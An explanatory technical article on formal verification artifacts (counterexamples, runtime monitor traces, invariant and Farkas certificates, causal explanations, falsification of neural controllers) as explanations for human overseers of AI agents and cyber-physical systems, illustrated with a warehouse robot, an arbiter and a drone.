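# Counterexamples, Monitor Traces and Proof Certificates as Explanations for Overseeing AI Agents

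## What do verification tools hand back to the people who run them?

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a system obeys a precisely written rule. Engineers apply it to microchips, to the protocols that keep databases in agreement, and to cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars, aircraft and robots. A verification tool reports whether the rule is satisfied or violated, usually with evidence. A counterexample is a run of the system that breaks the rule. A monitor trace is the log of a run, marked where the run broke the rule. A proof certificate is a proof that no run can break the rule, which a small independent program can check without relying on the tool that made it.

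Engineers have long used counterexamples, monitor traces and proof certificates to debug and certify conventional software. Researchers now ask whether this evidence can also help people oversee learned agents, whose choices come from training rather than hand-written rules. Examples include a neural network that steers a drone and a language model that books flights through software tools. The overseer is the person who must diagnose the agent's failures, intervene during a run, or decide whether to deploy it. Mitsch, in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argued that models, monitors and proofs can both establish that a machine is safe and explain the evidence for its safety to different audiences at the level of detail each one needs.

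Whether a counterexample or a proof counts as an explanation depends partly on the definition of "explanation". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it broadly as anything that supports or gives grounds for what a system did or how it came to do it. Counterexamples, monitor traces and proof certificates all easily qualify, because the definition sets no standard of quality.

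### A model, a rule and a run

Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross a lane that forklift trucks use, and a gate guards the crossing. The trucks wait while the gate is open and drive once it closes. The safety rule is that the gate must be open whenever the robot is on the crossing.

To check such a rule before anyone builds the machine, an engineer writes a system model. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) uses the usual form, which consists of a condition that describes the initial states and a set of transitions from one state to the next. A state is one value for every variable, here the position of the gate, the position of the robot and the contents of the robot's memory. Each action has a guard, which is the condition under which it can happen, and an effect on the variables. A trace is the recorded or simulated sequence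 of states in one run.

The rule becomes a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) defines its operators for traces that end, such as flight recordings. "Always p" holds at a point in the trace if p is true there and at every later point, so one exception falsifies it. "Eventually p" holds if p is true at that point or a later one. "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every point before that.

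There is also a weak "until", which does not require q ever to come true. Luvini and colleagues use it for clearances. An aircraft must not land until the controller has cleared it, but an aircraft that never gets a clearance and never lands has not broken the rule.

None of these operators measures elapsed time. For deadlines, engineers add a bound in seconds. In the air traffic example, a pilot who receives an instruction to descend must read it back within thirty seconds, which in symbols is

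G(instruction → F≤30 readback)

where G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and the arrow for "if ... then". Because "always" stands on the outside, every instruction starts its own thirty-second clock. A crew that reads the instruction back after eight seconds has complied. The robot's rule needs no clock:

G(robot on crossing → gate open)

A robot that never moves satisfies this formula. An owner who also wants the robot to get across needs a second rule that includes an "eventually".

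### The faulty design

In the first design, the robot checks the gate and stores a clearance in its memory if the gate is open. It may enter the crossing while it has a clearance stored, and it deletes the clearance when it leaves. The gate may open at any time and may close whenever the robot is off the crossing. The robot's rules and the gate's rules each look sensible on their own, since both take the other's state into account.

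Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a system model for one that breaks the specification. Here, three variables with two values each give eight combinations. The system can reach six of them, and one of those six breaks the rule. The shortest path to it takes three actions.

| State | Action just taken | Gate | Robot | Clearance stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | open | off the crossing | no |
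| 2 | robot looks | open | off the crossing | yes |
| 3 | gate closes | closed | off the crossing | yes |
| 4 | robot enters | closed | on the crossing | yes |

This is the counterexample. It is a path from the initial state to a violating state, with the variables and their values at each step, much like those that Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) describe for engineers at the car supplier Bosch in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. The engineer must then find the fault by hand. The rule breaks at state 4, but the action that leads there followed its guard exactly. The fault is that nothing keeps the gate open between the look and the entry. The table contains all the information needed to see this, but nothing in it marks the fault. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, argue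 that a counterexample gives the engineer knowledge *that* the system breaks its specification, with a justification anyone can check, but only a rudimentary understanding of why. They survey causal analyses that try to explain why by identifying the events that caused the violation.

Suppose nobody ran the model checker, and the same run happens in the warehouse. The robot's log has four entries, at 0, 2, 5 and 6 seconds. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a trace against a specification, either while the system runs or afterwards. At 0, 2 and 5 seconds the monitor reports no violation, but it cannot yet confirm that the rule is satisfied because the run is still going on. At 6 seconds it reports a violation. The monitor that Luvini and colleagues built for air traffic returns the earliest failing position in the trace and the facts that hold there. For the robot, it would return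 position 4, at 6 seconds, with the robot on the crossing and the gate closed.

The monitor needs no model of the system, and the failure it reports really happened, but it checks only the run it observes. If the gate happened to stay open during the next thousand crossings, the faulty design would produce a thousand logs with no failures. The log may also contain less information than the model. If it records the gate and the robot's position but not the robot's memory, the overseer sees the robot drive onto a closed crossing for no apparent reason. Luvini and colleagues give a similar warning about their monitor's verdicts. When it reports a missing authorisation, the controller either never gave one or gave it before the recording began, and only other observations can show which.

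### The repaired design

The repair replaces the stored clearance with a lock. The robot must hold the lock to enter and keeps it until it has left. It can take the lock only while the gate is open, and the gate cannot close while the robot holds the lock.

To show that this design never breaks the rule, it is not enough to try runs, because there are infinitely many of them. The standard method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur (2026), in *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols*, state the three requirements: the condition holds in the initial state, every action preserves it, and it implies the safety rule. For the robot, this condition works:

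(on the crossing → lock held) and (lock held → gate open)

At the start the robot is off the crossing and the lock is free, so both halves hold trivially. The last requirement is just as quick to check, because the robot holds the lock whenever it is on the crossing, and the gate is open whenever the robot holds the lock. Only the actions still need to be checked.

| Action | Guard | Effect | Why both halves still hold |
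|---|---|---|---|
| Open gate | none | gate open | The second half needs an open gate and now has one; robot and lock are as before |
| Close gate | lock free | gate closed | With the lock free, the second half requires nothing; robot and lock are as before |
| Take lock | gate open, lock free | lock held | The gate is open, and the first half needs at most that the robot holds the lock |
| Enter | lock held, robot off | robot on | The robot holds the lock; lock and gate are as before |
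| Leave | robot on | robot off | The first half requires nothing of a robot off the crossing |
| Release lock | lock held, robot off | lock free | Robot off and lock free, so neither half requires anything |

The certificate consists of the invariant and these eight checks (one for the start, six for the actions, one for the rule). A reader can redo the checks in a couple of minutes, and a program can redo them almost instantly. Together, the checks cover runs of any length.

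The rule mentions only the robot and the gate, but the proof also needs the lock because the rule fails the check on its own, even though it is true in every run. The rule allows two states that no run reaches but from which the next step could break it. In the first, the robot is off the crossing and holds the lock while the gate is closed, so the robot could enter on the next step. In the second, the robot is on the crossing with the gate open and the lock free, so the gate could close on the next step. Of the eight combinations of values, the rule allows six and the invariant allows four, because each half of the invariant excludes one of these two states.

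Larger systems have the same problem. *Scenario Proofs* works through a protocol in which computers in a ring elect a leader, where the first natural strengthening is true but not preserved. Ang and colleagues regard this as a mismatch with human reasoning, because designers convince themselves by walking through runs that could happen, while searching for an invariant makes them consider states that never occur. That counts against the invariant as an explanation, although they also note that a finished invariant can mirror the chain of events a designer would describe. The robot's invariant does this rather well: the robot enters only with the lock, and takes the lock only when the gate is open.

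For machines that move continuously, engineers use related certificates such as barrier functions, which mark a boundary that the motion never crosses. Every certificate applies only to the model, so it does not cover events the model leaves out, such as a gate's motor slipping while the lock is held. The model is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

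### What the overseer has to do with them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when they must, to reduce risk. It separates real-time work, such as stopping a single bad output, from slower work, such as redesigning or retraining the system. For someone who holds a counterexample, a log or a certificate, oversight consists of three tasks.

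People diagnose failures mostly from traces. After an accident, the monitor's log is the place to start. A counterexample from the model then shows whether the design permits such a run or something outside the model went wrong.

The monitor is the only one of the three that works on a run as it happens, so only it can help with intervening during the run, but its alarm may come too late. In the log above, the alarm comes at 6 seconds, when the robot is already in the lane and the trucks are free to drive. A stricter rule, "whenever the robot has a clearance stored, the gate is open", is violated at 5 seconds, before the robot moves. The extra second is enough for an automatic stop but probably not for a person to react, and the stricter rule works only if the log includes the robot's memory. The need for this kind of intervention may be greater with language-model agents. *AI Agents Push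 Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must assess agents while they run, because reviewing outputs misses errors and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

The decision whether to deploy relies on the certificate, the only artifact that covers all runs of the model. A single realistic counterexample is enough to send a design back for revision. Clean logs are weaker evidence than they look, as the thousand lucky crossings show, but people rely on such evidence. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one technology company, about how they oversee software agents. The developers set controls beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat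 passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### Four tests of an explanation

An artifact can be relevant to the right task and still be a poor explanation. A good explanation must be faithful, cover what matters, be short enough to use, and be understandable to its reader. These criteria draw on a wider literature that includes *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of research on explaining machine-learning models. The review lists twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness ("nothing but the truth"), completeness ("the whole truth") and compactness ("less is more").

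An explanation is faithful if the evidence supports every claim in it. "The robot entered because its camera failed" is unfaithful to the counterexample above, which contains no camera failure. "The robot was on the crossing while the gate was closed" is faithful but incomplete, because it omits that the gate closed after the robot had looked.

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, quantified the first two tests. One neural network writes an English explanation of a certificate or counterexample, a second tries to rebuild the original from that explanation alone, and a program compares the two. Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that were in the original, and coverage is the share of original facts that were recovered. The robot's counterexample has twelve values, three variables in each of four states. If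 an explanation lets the second network recover six of them but adds one invented fact, its soundness is 6/7 and its coverage is 6/12. On 420 test cases from financial compliance, 90.0 per cent of the trained system's explanations passed the soundness check, against 76.1 per cent for the best combination of general-purpose language models. No person reads the explanations in this measurement, so it is evidence about faithfulness and coverage but not about whether people understand them.

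High coverage is not always desirable, either. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that listing every state of a ten-step path can make an explanation less clear, whereas leaving states out of an invariant can undermine the proof. The robot's invariant, for example, would prove nothing if half of it were missing. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar tension between accuracy and meaning, since a detailed account may reflect the system correctly but be useless to part of its audience. Mitsch gives the extreme case of computer-checked proofs with millions of steps, which suit a checking program but hardly suit a human reader.

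Only a reader's performance can show whether they have understood. For the faulty crossing, we could ask whether it would help if the robot looked at the gate twice before entering. It would not, because the gate can still close after the second look, but someone who has only memorised the four states may well say yes.

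## What does a model checker's counterexample explain?

A model checker finds a counterexample by searching from the model's initial states. It adds the states that each possible action leads to, and repeats this until it reaches a state that breaks the rule or runs out of new states. If it explores every state one step away before any state two steps away, and so on, the first counterexample it finds is also a shortest one. The warehouse robot's faulty run of three actions is a shortest counterexample. A search that follows one path as far as it goes before backing up may return a much longer run for the same fault.

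This method works for the robot's safety rule, because nothing that happens after a bad state can mend the violation.

### Why some counterexamples end in a loop

Rules with "eventually" need a different kind of evidence. Suppose the repaired design, in which the robot needs a lock to enter, also has a rule that the robot must eventually get onto the crossing. A robot that has stood still for an hour has not broken this rule, because it could still take the lock and enter in the next minute. The same is true after a day or a year, so no finite run can break the rule.

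An infinite run can violate a rule of the form "every request eventually gets an answer". The gate can close while the lock is free and then open again, which returns the system to its initial state, so the gate can keep closing and opening forever while the robot waits. A model checker reports such a run as a lasso, which is a finite stem (empty here) followed by a loop that repeats forever. *Causality Checking for Liveness Properties* describes the typical case for such rules, in which the request occurs in the stem and the answer occurs neither in the rest of the stem nor in the loop.

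If a model has finitely many states and some infinite run breaks the rule, then some lasso (a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever) breaks it too. To find one, the model checker translates the negated rule into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the rule. It then runs the automaton alongside the model and looks for a reachable cycle on which the automaton accepts.

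The robot's lasso proves that the rule fails in the model, but it doesn't show why. The robot could have crossed whenever the gate was open, and it stays put only because the model never requires it to move. An engineer would probably add an assumption that the robot moves when it can, rather than change the design. Winter and Zimmermann (2024), in *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers*, call generating counterexamples the "killer application" of model checking, but an engineer must still check that the real system can behave as the simplified model does.

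### What researchers have done with the raw trace

*A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) reviews 116 publications that try to make counterexamples easier to understand. Engineers need this help partly because counterexamples are often long and cryptic, and many of their states and variables are irrelevant to the violation.

Most of the 116 publications surveyed concern how to present or shorten a counterexample. Of these 116, 54 draw the counterexample, for instance as a state machine or a sequence diagram, 35 return a modified trace, and 17 describe it in words. Before presenting the counterexample, 38 shorten it, nine pair it with a run that obeys the rule, and seven produce several counterexamples at once. Only eight add further information, such as which values mattered for the violation.

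Kaleeswaran and colleagues identify several gaps in the research. Only one publication in their review explains violations of rules with deadlines, though *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) has since done so for a logic with time bounds. Only 11 per cent deal with "eventually" rules alone. They also ask for more work on systems with random behaviour, although ten of the 38 shortening methods already handle them. There is least evidence about readers. Of the 97 publications that evaluate their method, 85 rely on worked cases and six on a user study. In one of those six, 17 developers spent longer on the original counterexamples than on the shortened ones.

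However, shortening a counterexample is not enough. The robot's counterexample is already as short as possible, but a reader still has to work out which of its twelve values mattered.

### Causes on the trace

The simplest way to pick out what mattered is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In the last state of the robot's run, the rule would hold if either the gate were open or the robot were off the crossing, so both values pass the test.

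The but-for test fails in cases philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, retells a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

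The but-for test also fails when an outcome is over-determined, meaning that each of several causes would be enough to produce it alone. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that signals a, b and c must all be on at every step, and a run in which all three are off from the start. Switching on any single signal leaves the rule broken, so under the test the violation has no cause.

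The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing hypothetical changes elsewhere, which they call contingencies. On their definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, the outcome depends on the event. The outcome must also survive the contingency if the event stays as it was, even when the steps between them take their actual values.
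3. No smaller part of the event would do.

For the three signals, the contingency is switching on b and c. The rule then fails only because of a, so a is a cause. By the same reasoning, b and c are also causes.

For Suzy and Billy, the model must record whether each rock hits the bottle, and Billy's rock can hit only if Suzy's has not. If Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. If Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle in the actual events, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives even when he throws, so his throw is not a cause. If the model recorded only the throws, the same definition would make Billy's throw a cause as well. Chockler concludes that what counts as a cause depends partly on the model.

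Beer and colleagues adapted this definition to counterexamples and built it into RuleBase, IBM's tool for verifying chips. They treat the trace as a grid with one cell for each variable at each step. A cell is a cause of the first failure if switching its value would stop the rule from failing, possibly after switching other values that also count against the rule. The tool marks these cells with red dots. In one example, a chip must not start a new transaction until it has received the status of the previous one and is ready. One dot marks the start signal at step 9, because the rule would not fail there without that start.

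The method would put two dots on the robot's counterexample, one on the closed gate and one on the robot's position, both in the last state. It would put none on the robot's look or the closing of the gate, because it uses only the trace and the rule, not the model. The model was left out deliberately, since the engineer who checks a chip is often not the one who designed it and first needs to know when and how the rule failed. Leaving it out also reduces the computation needed and lets the method work on traces from any tool, including simulations. But the dots do not show the robot's fault, which lies between the look and the entry.

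Red dots are also of little use for simple "eventually" rules. If p must eventually hold and never does, making p true at any step would satisfy the rule. Every step of the infinite run is therefore a cause, so the dots don't rule out any step.

Chockler and Halpern added a way to rank causes. If k other changes are needed before the outcome depends on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has responsibility 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. In the example with three signals, each signal has responsibility 1/3.

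Finding the exact set of causes on a trace is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. RuleBase therefore computes an approximation in time proportional to the length of the trace and the size of the rule. According to Chockler, the approximation matches the exact answer on all but contrived examples, and the tool's users rely on it extensively.

### Causes that extend over time

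To explain why the system behaved as it did, the analysis needs the model, because it must compute how the system would have responded to different inputs. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) does this by chaining together copies of the system, one for each step of the counterexample. At any step, the analysis can change an input and let the system react, or apply a contingency by holding an output at the value it had in the counterexample.

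The causes it finds are still lists of individual events, which are poorly suited to runs that never end. Later work describes a cause as a property of the whole run, such as "the input was on at the first two steps". *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) gives an example in which this two-step cause makes an output recur forever. If the input is off at either step and stays off afterwards, the output never occurs.

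*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) applies temporal causes to a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step and the first bid wins. Nobody bids at step 1, Bidder 2 bids at step 2, and Bidders 1 and 3 bid at step 3, so Bidder 2 wins. Bidder 1 wants to know why they lost. To find the cause, the analysis varies Bidder 1's bids, keeps everything else fixed, and looks for the smallest changes that would have let Bidder 1 win. A bid at step 1 would have won outright, and a bid at step 2 would have tied with Bidder 2 and might have won. Bidder 1 therefore lost because they did not bid at step 1 or step 2.

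In a blind auction, Bidder 1 may be unable to work this out, because they see only their own bids and the auctioneer's actions. For all they know, Bidder 2 bid at step 1, in which case a bid at step 2 would have been too late. Bidder 1 knows the cause only if the auction reveals more, such as everybody's bids, which reduces the other bidders' privacy. Finkbeiner and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether a system always reveals enough for a given participant to know the cause, and ran it on models with up to several thousand states. An overseer with an incomplete log has the same problem as Bidder 1, because a definition of cause does not help if the log fits two runs with different causes.

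### A biased arbiter

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, adapt two further kinds of explanation from research on machine-learning classifiers. Their running example is an arbiter that shares a resource between two users. It grants every request from user 1, but grants requests from user 2 only if user 1 has never made one, so a single request from user 1 permanently locks out user 2.

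The rule is that user 2 must eventually get a grant. In the counterexample, both users request a grant at every step, and user 1 gets every grant. The counterexample is a lasso with a one-step loop, and it contains infinitely many requests.

A sufficient reason is a set of input events that guarantees the outcome however all the other inputs change. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. In this run, user 1's request at step 0 is enough on its own. After that request, user 2 never gets a grant, whatever either user does later. User 1's request at step 1 would not be enough, because without the request at step 0, user 2 would already have received a grant by then.

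A contrastive explanation is another run of the same system in which the outcome does not occur. It is minimal if no other such run changes only some of the inputs that it changes. For user 2's complaint, the definition gives a run that differs from the counterexample in one request.

| Step | Requests in the counterexample | Grant | Requests in the contrastive run | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
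| 0 | users 1 and 2 | user 1 | user 2 | user 2 |
| 1 | users 1 and 2 | user 1 | users 1 and 2 | user 1 |
| 2 and later | users 1 and 2 | user 1 | users 1 and 2 | user 1 |

Here both explanations point to the same request, but they can differ. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also ask why user 1 eventually gets a grant in the counterexample. Each of user 1's infinitely many requests is by itself a minimal sufficient reason. User 1 avoids getting a grant only by never making a request, so the contrastive run is the one in which only user 2 makes requests. In general, a minimal contrastive run must change at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason.

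Sometimes no minimal set of events exists. Suppose we ask why user 1 gets grants infinitely often. Any infinite set of user 1's requests guarantees this, and it still does after one request is removed, so the set can always shrink. The solution is to state the reason as a temporal property, in this case "user 1 makes requests infinitely often". Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that a most general reason of this kind always exists and is unique.

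The most general reason can be too general to be useful, because it describes every sequence of inputs that leads to the outcome, regardless of which run is being explained. For user 2's complaint, this reason is "user 2 does not ask before user 1 first asks". It also covers runs in which user 2 never asks, so it does not help a user 2 who asked at every step.

### What the explanations cost to compute

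Checking whether a proposed set of events is a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, but the best known methods can take exponential time. Model checking for temporal logic is in the same class, so checking an explanation is no harder in principle than the check that produced the counterexample. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that checking temporal reasons and minimal contrastive runs is also PSPACE-complete. For minimal sets of events, they prove only that the check is at least this hard, and their method can take doubly exponential time. Their bound for finding such a set is triply exponential in the length of the rule.

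These are worst cases, and much of the growth comes from the length of the rule, which for the arbiter is only a few symbols. On seven small examples, the prototype checked a temporal reason in about 0.4 seconds each, while an existing tool for actual causes took between 0.5 and 20 seconds. Finding the most general reason took about 12 milliseconds on each of six examples. The timings show that the method is practical for models of this size, but not how it would perform on large ones, because the prototype is not yet automated and the system and run for each test were hard-coded. The two checking tools disagreed on two of the seven candidate explanations because they apply different definitions.

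### Blame, repair and prevention

The right definition for an overseer depends on what they want to do next, and the example of Suzy and Billy shows how the definitions differ. The actual cause of the broken bottle is Suzy's throw. The two minimal sufficient reasons are Suzy's throw and Billy's throw, since either would have broken the bottle. In the closest run where the bottle survives, neither of them throws.

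Actual causes are useful for assigning blame because they depend on what happened. An investigator deciding who broke the bottle needs to know that Billy's rock never touched it. But cause and blame can differ when people lack information. In Chockler's example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

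Sufficient reasons suit repair because they show how little it takes to cause the failure. An engineer who protects the bottle only from Suzy has not fixed the problem. In the arbiter, one request at step 0 determines the outcome whatever follows, which suggests that the arbiter never clears the request. The engineer should then look for a state that the arbiter enters and cannot leave.

A contrastive run helps prevent the failure by showing a specific change somebody can make. User 2 would have got a grant if user 1 had held back for one step. Even if nobody can redesign the arbiter soon, the users can agree that user 1 will hold back.

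All the explanations of the arbiter's failure point to a request by user 1, who did nothing wrong. Under the definitions used, reasons come from the inputs, but the fault is in the arbiter's rules. The explanations identify what triggers the failure, and the overseer still has to judge whether the trigger or the system's response to it should change.

### When one run proves nothing

So far, a single run has been enough to break a rule, but it is not enough when the rule limits a probability. Suppose the rule is that a delivery drone may crash on at most 10 per cent of its flights. A run that ends in a crash does not break this rule, because it allows some crashes.

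Suppose the model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state, and three paths lead to a crash.

| What happens on the way | Probability of this | Probability of a crash afterwards | Probability of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust of wind | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Low battery | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Sensor fault | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

The two most likely paths add up to 0.09, which is within the limit. Adding the third brings the total to 0.12, which breaks the rule, so the counterexample is all three paths. In general, adding paths from most to least likely until the total passes the limit gives the smallest set. With a limit of 0.08, the gust and the low battery would be enough.

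Loops make such sets large. Suppose that on each attempt to land, the drone crashes with probability 0.01, lands safely with probability 0.09, and otherwise tries again. The chance of an eventual crash is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.10. The path that crashes on the first attempt has probability 0.01, the one that crashes on the second has 0.009, and so on. A counterexample needs 22 of these paths to show that the probability of a crash exceeds 0.09, and they differ only in how many times the drone retries before crashing. If the rule requires the probability to be strictly below 0.10, no finite set of paths can show a violation, because their probabilities always add up to less than 0.10.

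A critical subsystem avoids this problem. It is a part of the model where the probability of reaching the failure without leaving that part already exceeds the limit. In the landing example, it consists of the "trying to land" state and the crash. Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe how Wimmer and colleagues compute critical subsystems with as few states as possible by turning the search into an optimisation problem for a constraint solver. Other tools in the review start from a coarse version of the subsystem and let users expand only the parts that interest them. Some convert the failing paths into a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers already use to show which combinations of events lead to a hazard.

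The reader of a critical subsystem still has to trust the tool's arithmetic. Farkas certificates, which Funke, Jantsch and Baier developed for this kind of rule, make the arithmetic easy to check. The certificate gives each state a number that is meant to be no higher than the probability of a crash from there. For the drone, the numbers could be 0.5 for the gust, 0.5 for the low battery, 1 for the sensor fault and 0.12 for the start. A checker confirms that no state's number exceeds the average of the numbers of its successors, weighted by their probabilities, where a crash counts as 1 and a safe landing as 0. At the start, the average is

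0.10 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.12

If every state passes and every flight eventually ends, the crash probability is at least 0.12, and the rule fails. Numbers that are never lower than the weighted average instead prove that the probability stays within a limit.

The certificate also yields a critical subsystem, because the checker can ignore any state whose number is zero. With a limit of 0.08, the certificate could assign 0 to the sensor fault and 0.09 to the start. The check would still succeed, and the sensor fault would drop out of the explanation. A small subsystem therefore corresponds to a certificate with many zeros.

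Many models contain choices as well as chance. If the drone can choose between routes, its crash probability depends on how it chooses. A counterexample to "at most 0.10, whatever the choices" must then include a strategy, which fixes the choice in every state, and show that the crash probability under that strategy exceeds 0.10. A table of the strategy for a model with 10,000 states may have 10,000 rows. Brázdil and colleagues compress it into a small decision tree, which selects a choice by testing a few variables, such as the wind and the battery level. Their method gives more weight to the states that matter most for reaching the failure and can ignore those that hardly matter.

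Compression may change some of the choices, so the tree needs its own check. The model checker can fix the drone's choices according to the tree and recompute the crash probability. If the result is still above 0.10, the tree is itself part of a valid counterexample. If it has fallen to 0.09, the tree has left out a choice that the violation depended on.

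## How are failures of machines with neural controllers explained?

Model checking needs a model whose states a program can search. Such a model is hard to build for a self-driving car, because the car's position, speed and heading are continuous and its controller may be a trained neural network. Engineers can usually still simulate such a machine, so they can use falsification, which means running the simulator repeatedly to look for a run that breaks the specification.

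### Searching for a run that fails

A pass-or-fail verdict gives such a search little guidance. If the first hundred runs all satisfy the rule, the verdicts do not show which run came closest to violating it. Signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities such as speed, adds a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it. The size of the value shows by how much.

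Suppose a car's engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm) for the first ten seconds. For an "always" rule like this, the robustness value is the smallest gap between the limit and the signal. A run that peaks at 4,600 rpm scores 150, and one that peaks at 4,740 scores 10. *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Caldas, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) examines a run that peaked at about 4,754.4 rpm, which scores −4.4. An "eventually" rule uses the largest gap instead, because the signal only has to meet the rule at one moment.

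*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) uses a method called simulated annealing to search for inputs that push this robustness value below zero. In its engine example, a test drive consists of seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 seconds. The search starts from random values, changes them slightly and simulates the result. It keeps every change that lowers the robustness value. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps a change that raises the value by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. A change that raises the value by 10 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept when T is 20, but less than 1 per cent when T is 2.

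Ghazal and colleagues searched for violations of 15 requirements in three vehicle models, with 30 to 50 searches per requirement and up to 300 steps in each. They found violations of 13. The other two requirements may hold for every input, or the searches may have missed the inputs that break them. The searches also could not generate some inputs. With seven throttle values over 50 seconds, each value lasts about seven seconds, so no search of this kind can find a failure that needs a one-second tap on the pedal.

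When a falsifier runs out of time without finding a failure, it has proved nothing about the inputs it did not try, unlike a model checker, which has proved the rule for its model once it runs out of new states. The falsifier's result also doesn't give a failure rate, because a guided search does not draw drives at random from normal use. If 3,000 drives drawn at random from normal use all passed, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one drive in 1,000 fails. Exhaustive verification of the network could settle whether a failure exists, but it becomes very hard as systems grow.

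### Which obstacles were enough for the crash?

When a search finds a crash, the engineer has a complete recording of it but may not know which parts of the surroundings mattered. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. A neural network controls the car's steering and acceleration using images from a laser scanner. For each crash, the method searches for the smallest set of obstacles that would still produce the same crash.

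Each obstacle has a mask variable, which is 1 if the obstacle stays in place and 0 if the simulator removes it. Another variable is 1 if the new run ends in the same crash as the original. A set of obstacles is an explanation if the crash recurs when only their masks are 1, and no smaller part of the set also reproduces the crash. The shape of the track has no mask because a drive needs a track, so each explanation applies only to the original track.

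Researchers first used such masks on image classifiers, where a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black and the explanation is a small set of pixels that still produces the same label. But a classifier receives the whole image at once and returns a label from a fixed list, while a car senses its surroundings gradually and produces a path. Elimelech and colleagues show that the method can give wrong answers unless it is adapted to these differences.

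In one example, a car faces four obstacles and crashes before its scanner has detected the third and fourth. If any crash counted as the same outcome, the third obstacle could become an "explanation", because the car might hit it once the first two were gone. The adapted method therefore allows only observed obstacles in an explanation. The unobserved ones can still affect the test, since the car may reach them after the simulator has removed the others.

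In the same example, removing the second obstacle leads to a different crash. The remaining obstacles explain the new crash but not the original one. Elimelech and colleagues suggest counting two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. Requiring an identical path would be too strict, because almost any removal shifts the path slightly. The user can choose another definition, which may change the explanation.

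The exhaustive algorithm simulates every subset of the observed obstacles, which takes 64 runs for six obstacles and 1,024 for ten. The second algorithm uses the degree of responsibility from the previous section to decide which obstacles to try first. It removes random groups of obstacles in a fixed number of test runs, and ranks an obstacle higher the fewer others had to be removed with it to change the crash. It then puts the obstacles back, starting with the most responsible, until the original crash returns. An optional last step searches for a smaller explanation among the restored obstacles.

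Elimelech and colleagues tested both algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, with 200 test runs for the guided algorithm.

| Obstacles on the track | Smallest explanation | Runs, exhaustive | Explanation size, guided without last step | Runs, guided without last step | Runs, guided with last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 5 | 205 | 237 |
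| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 6 | 206 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 7 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 7.5 | 207 | 399 |

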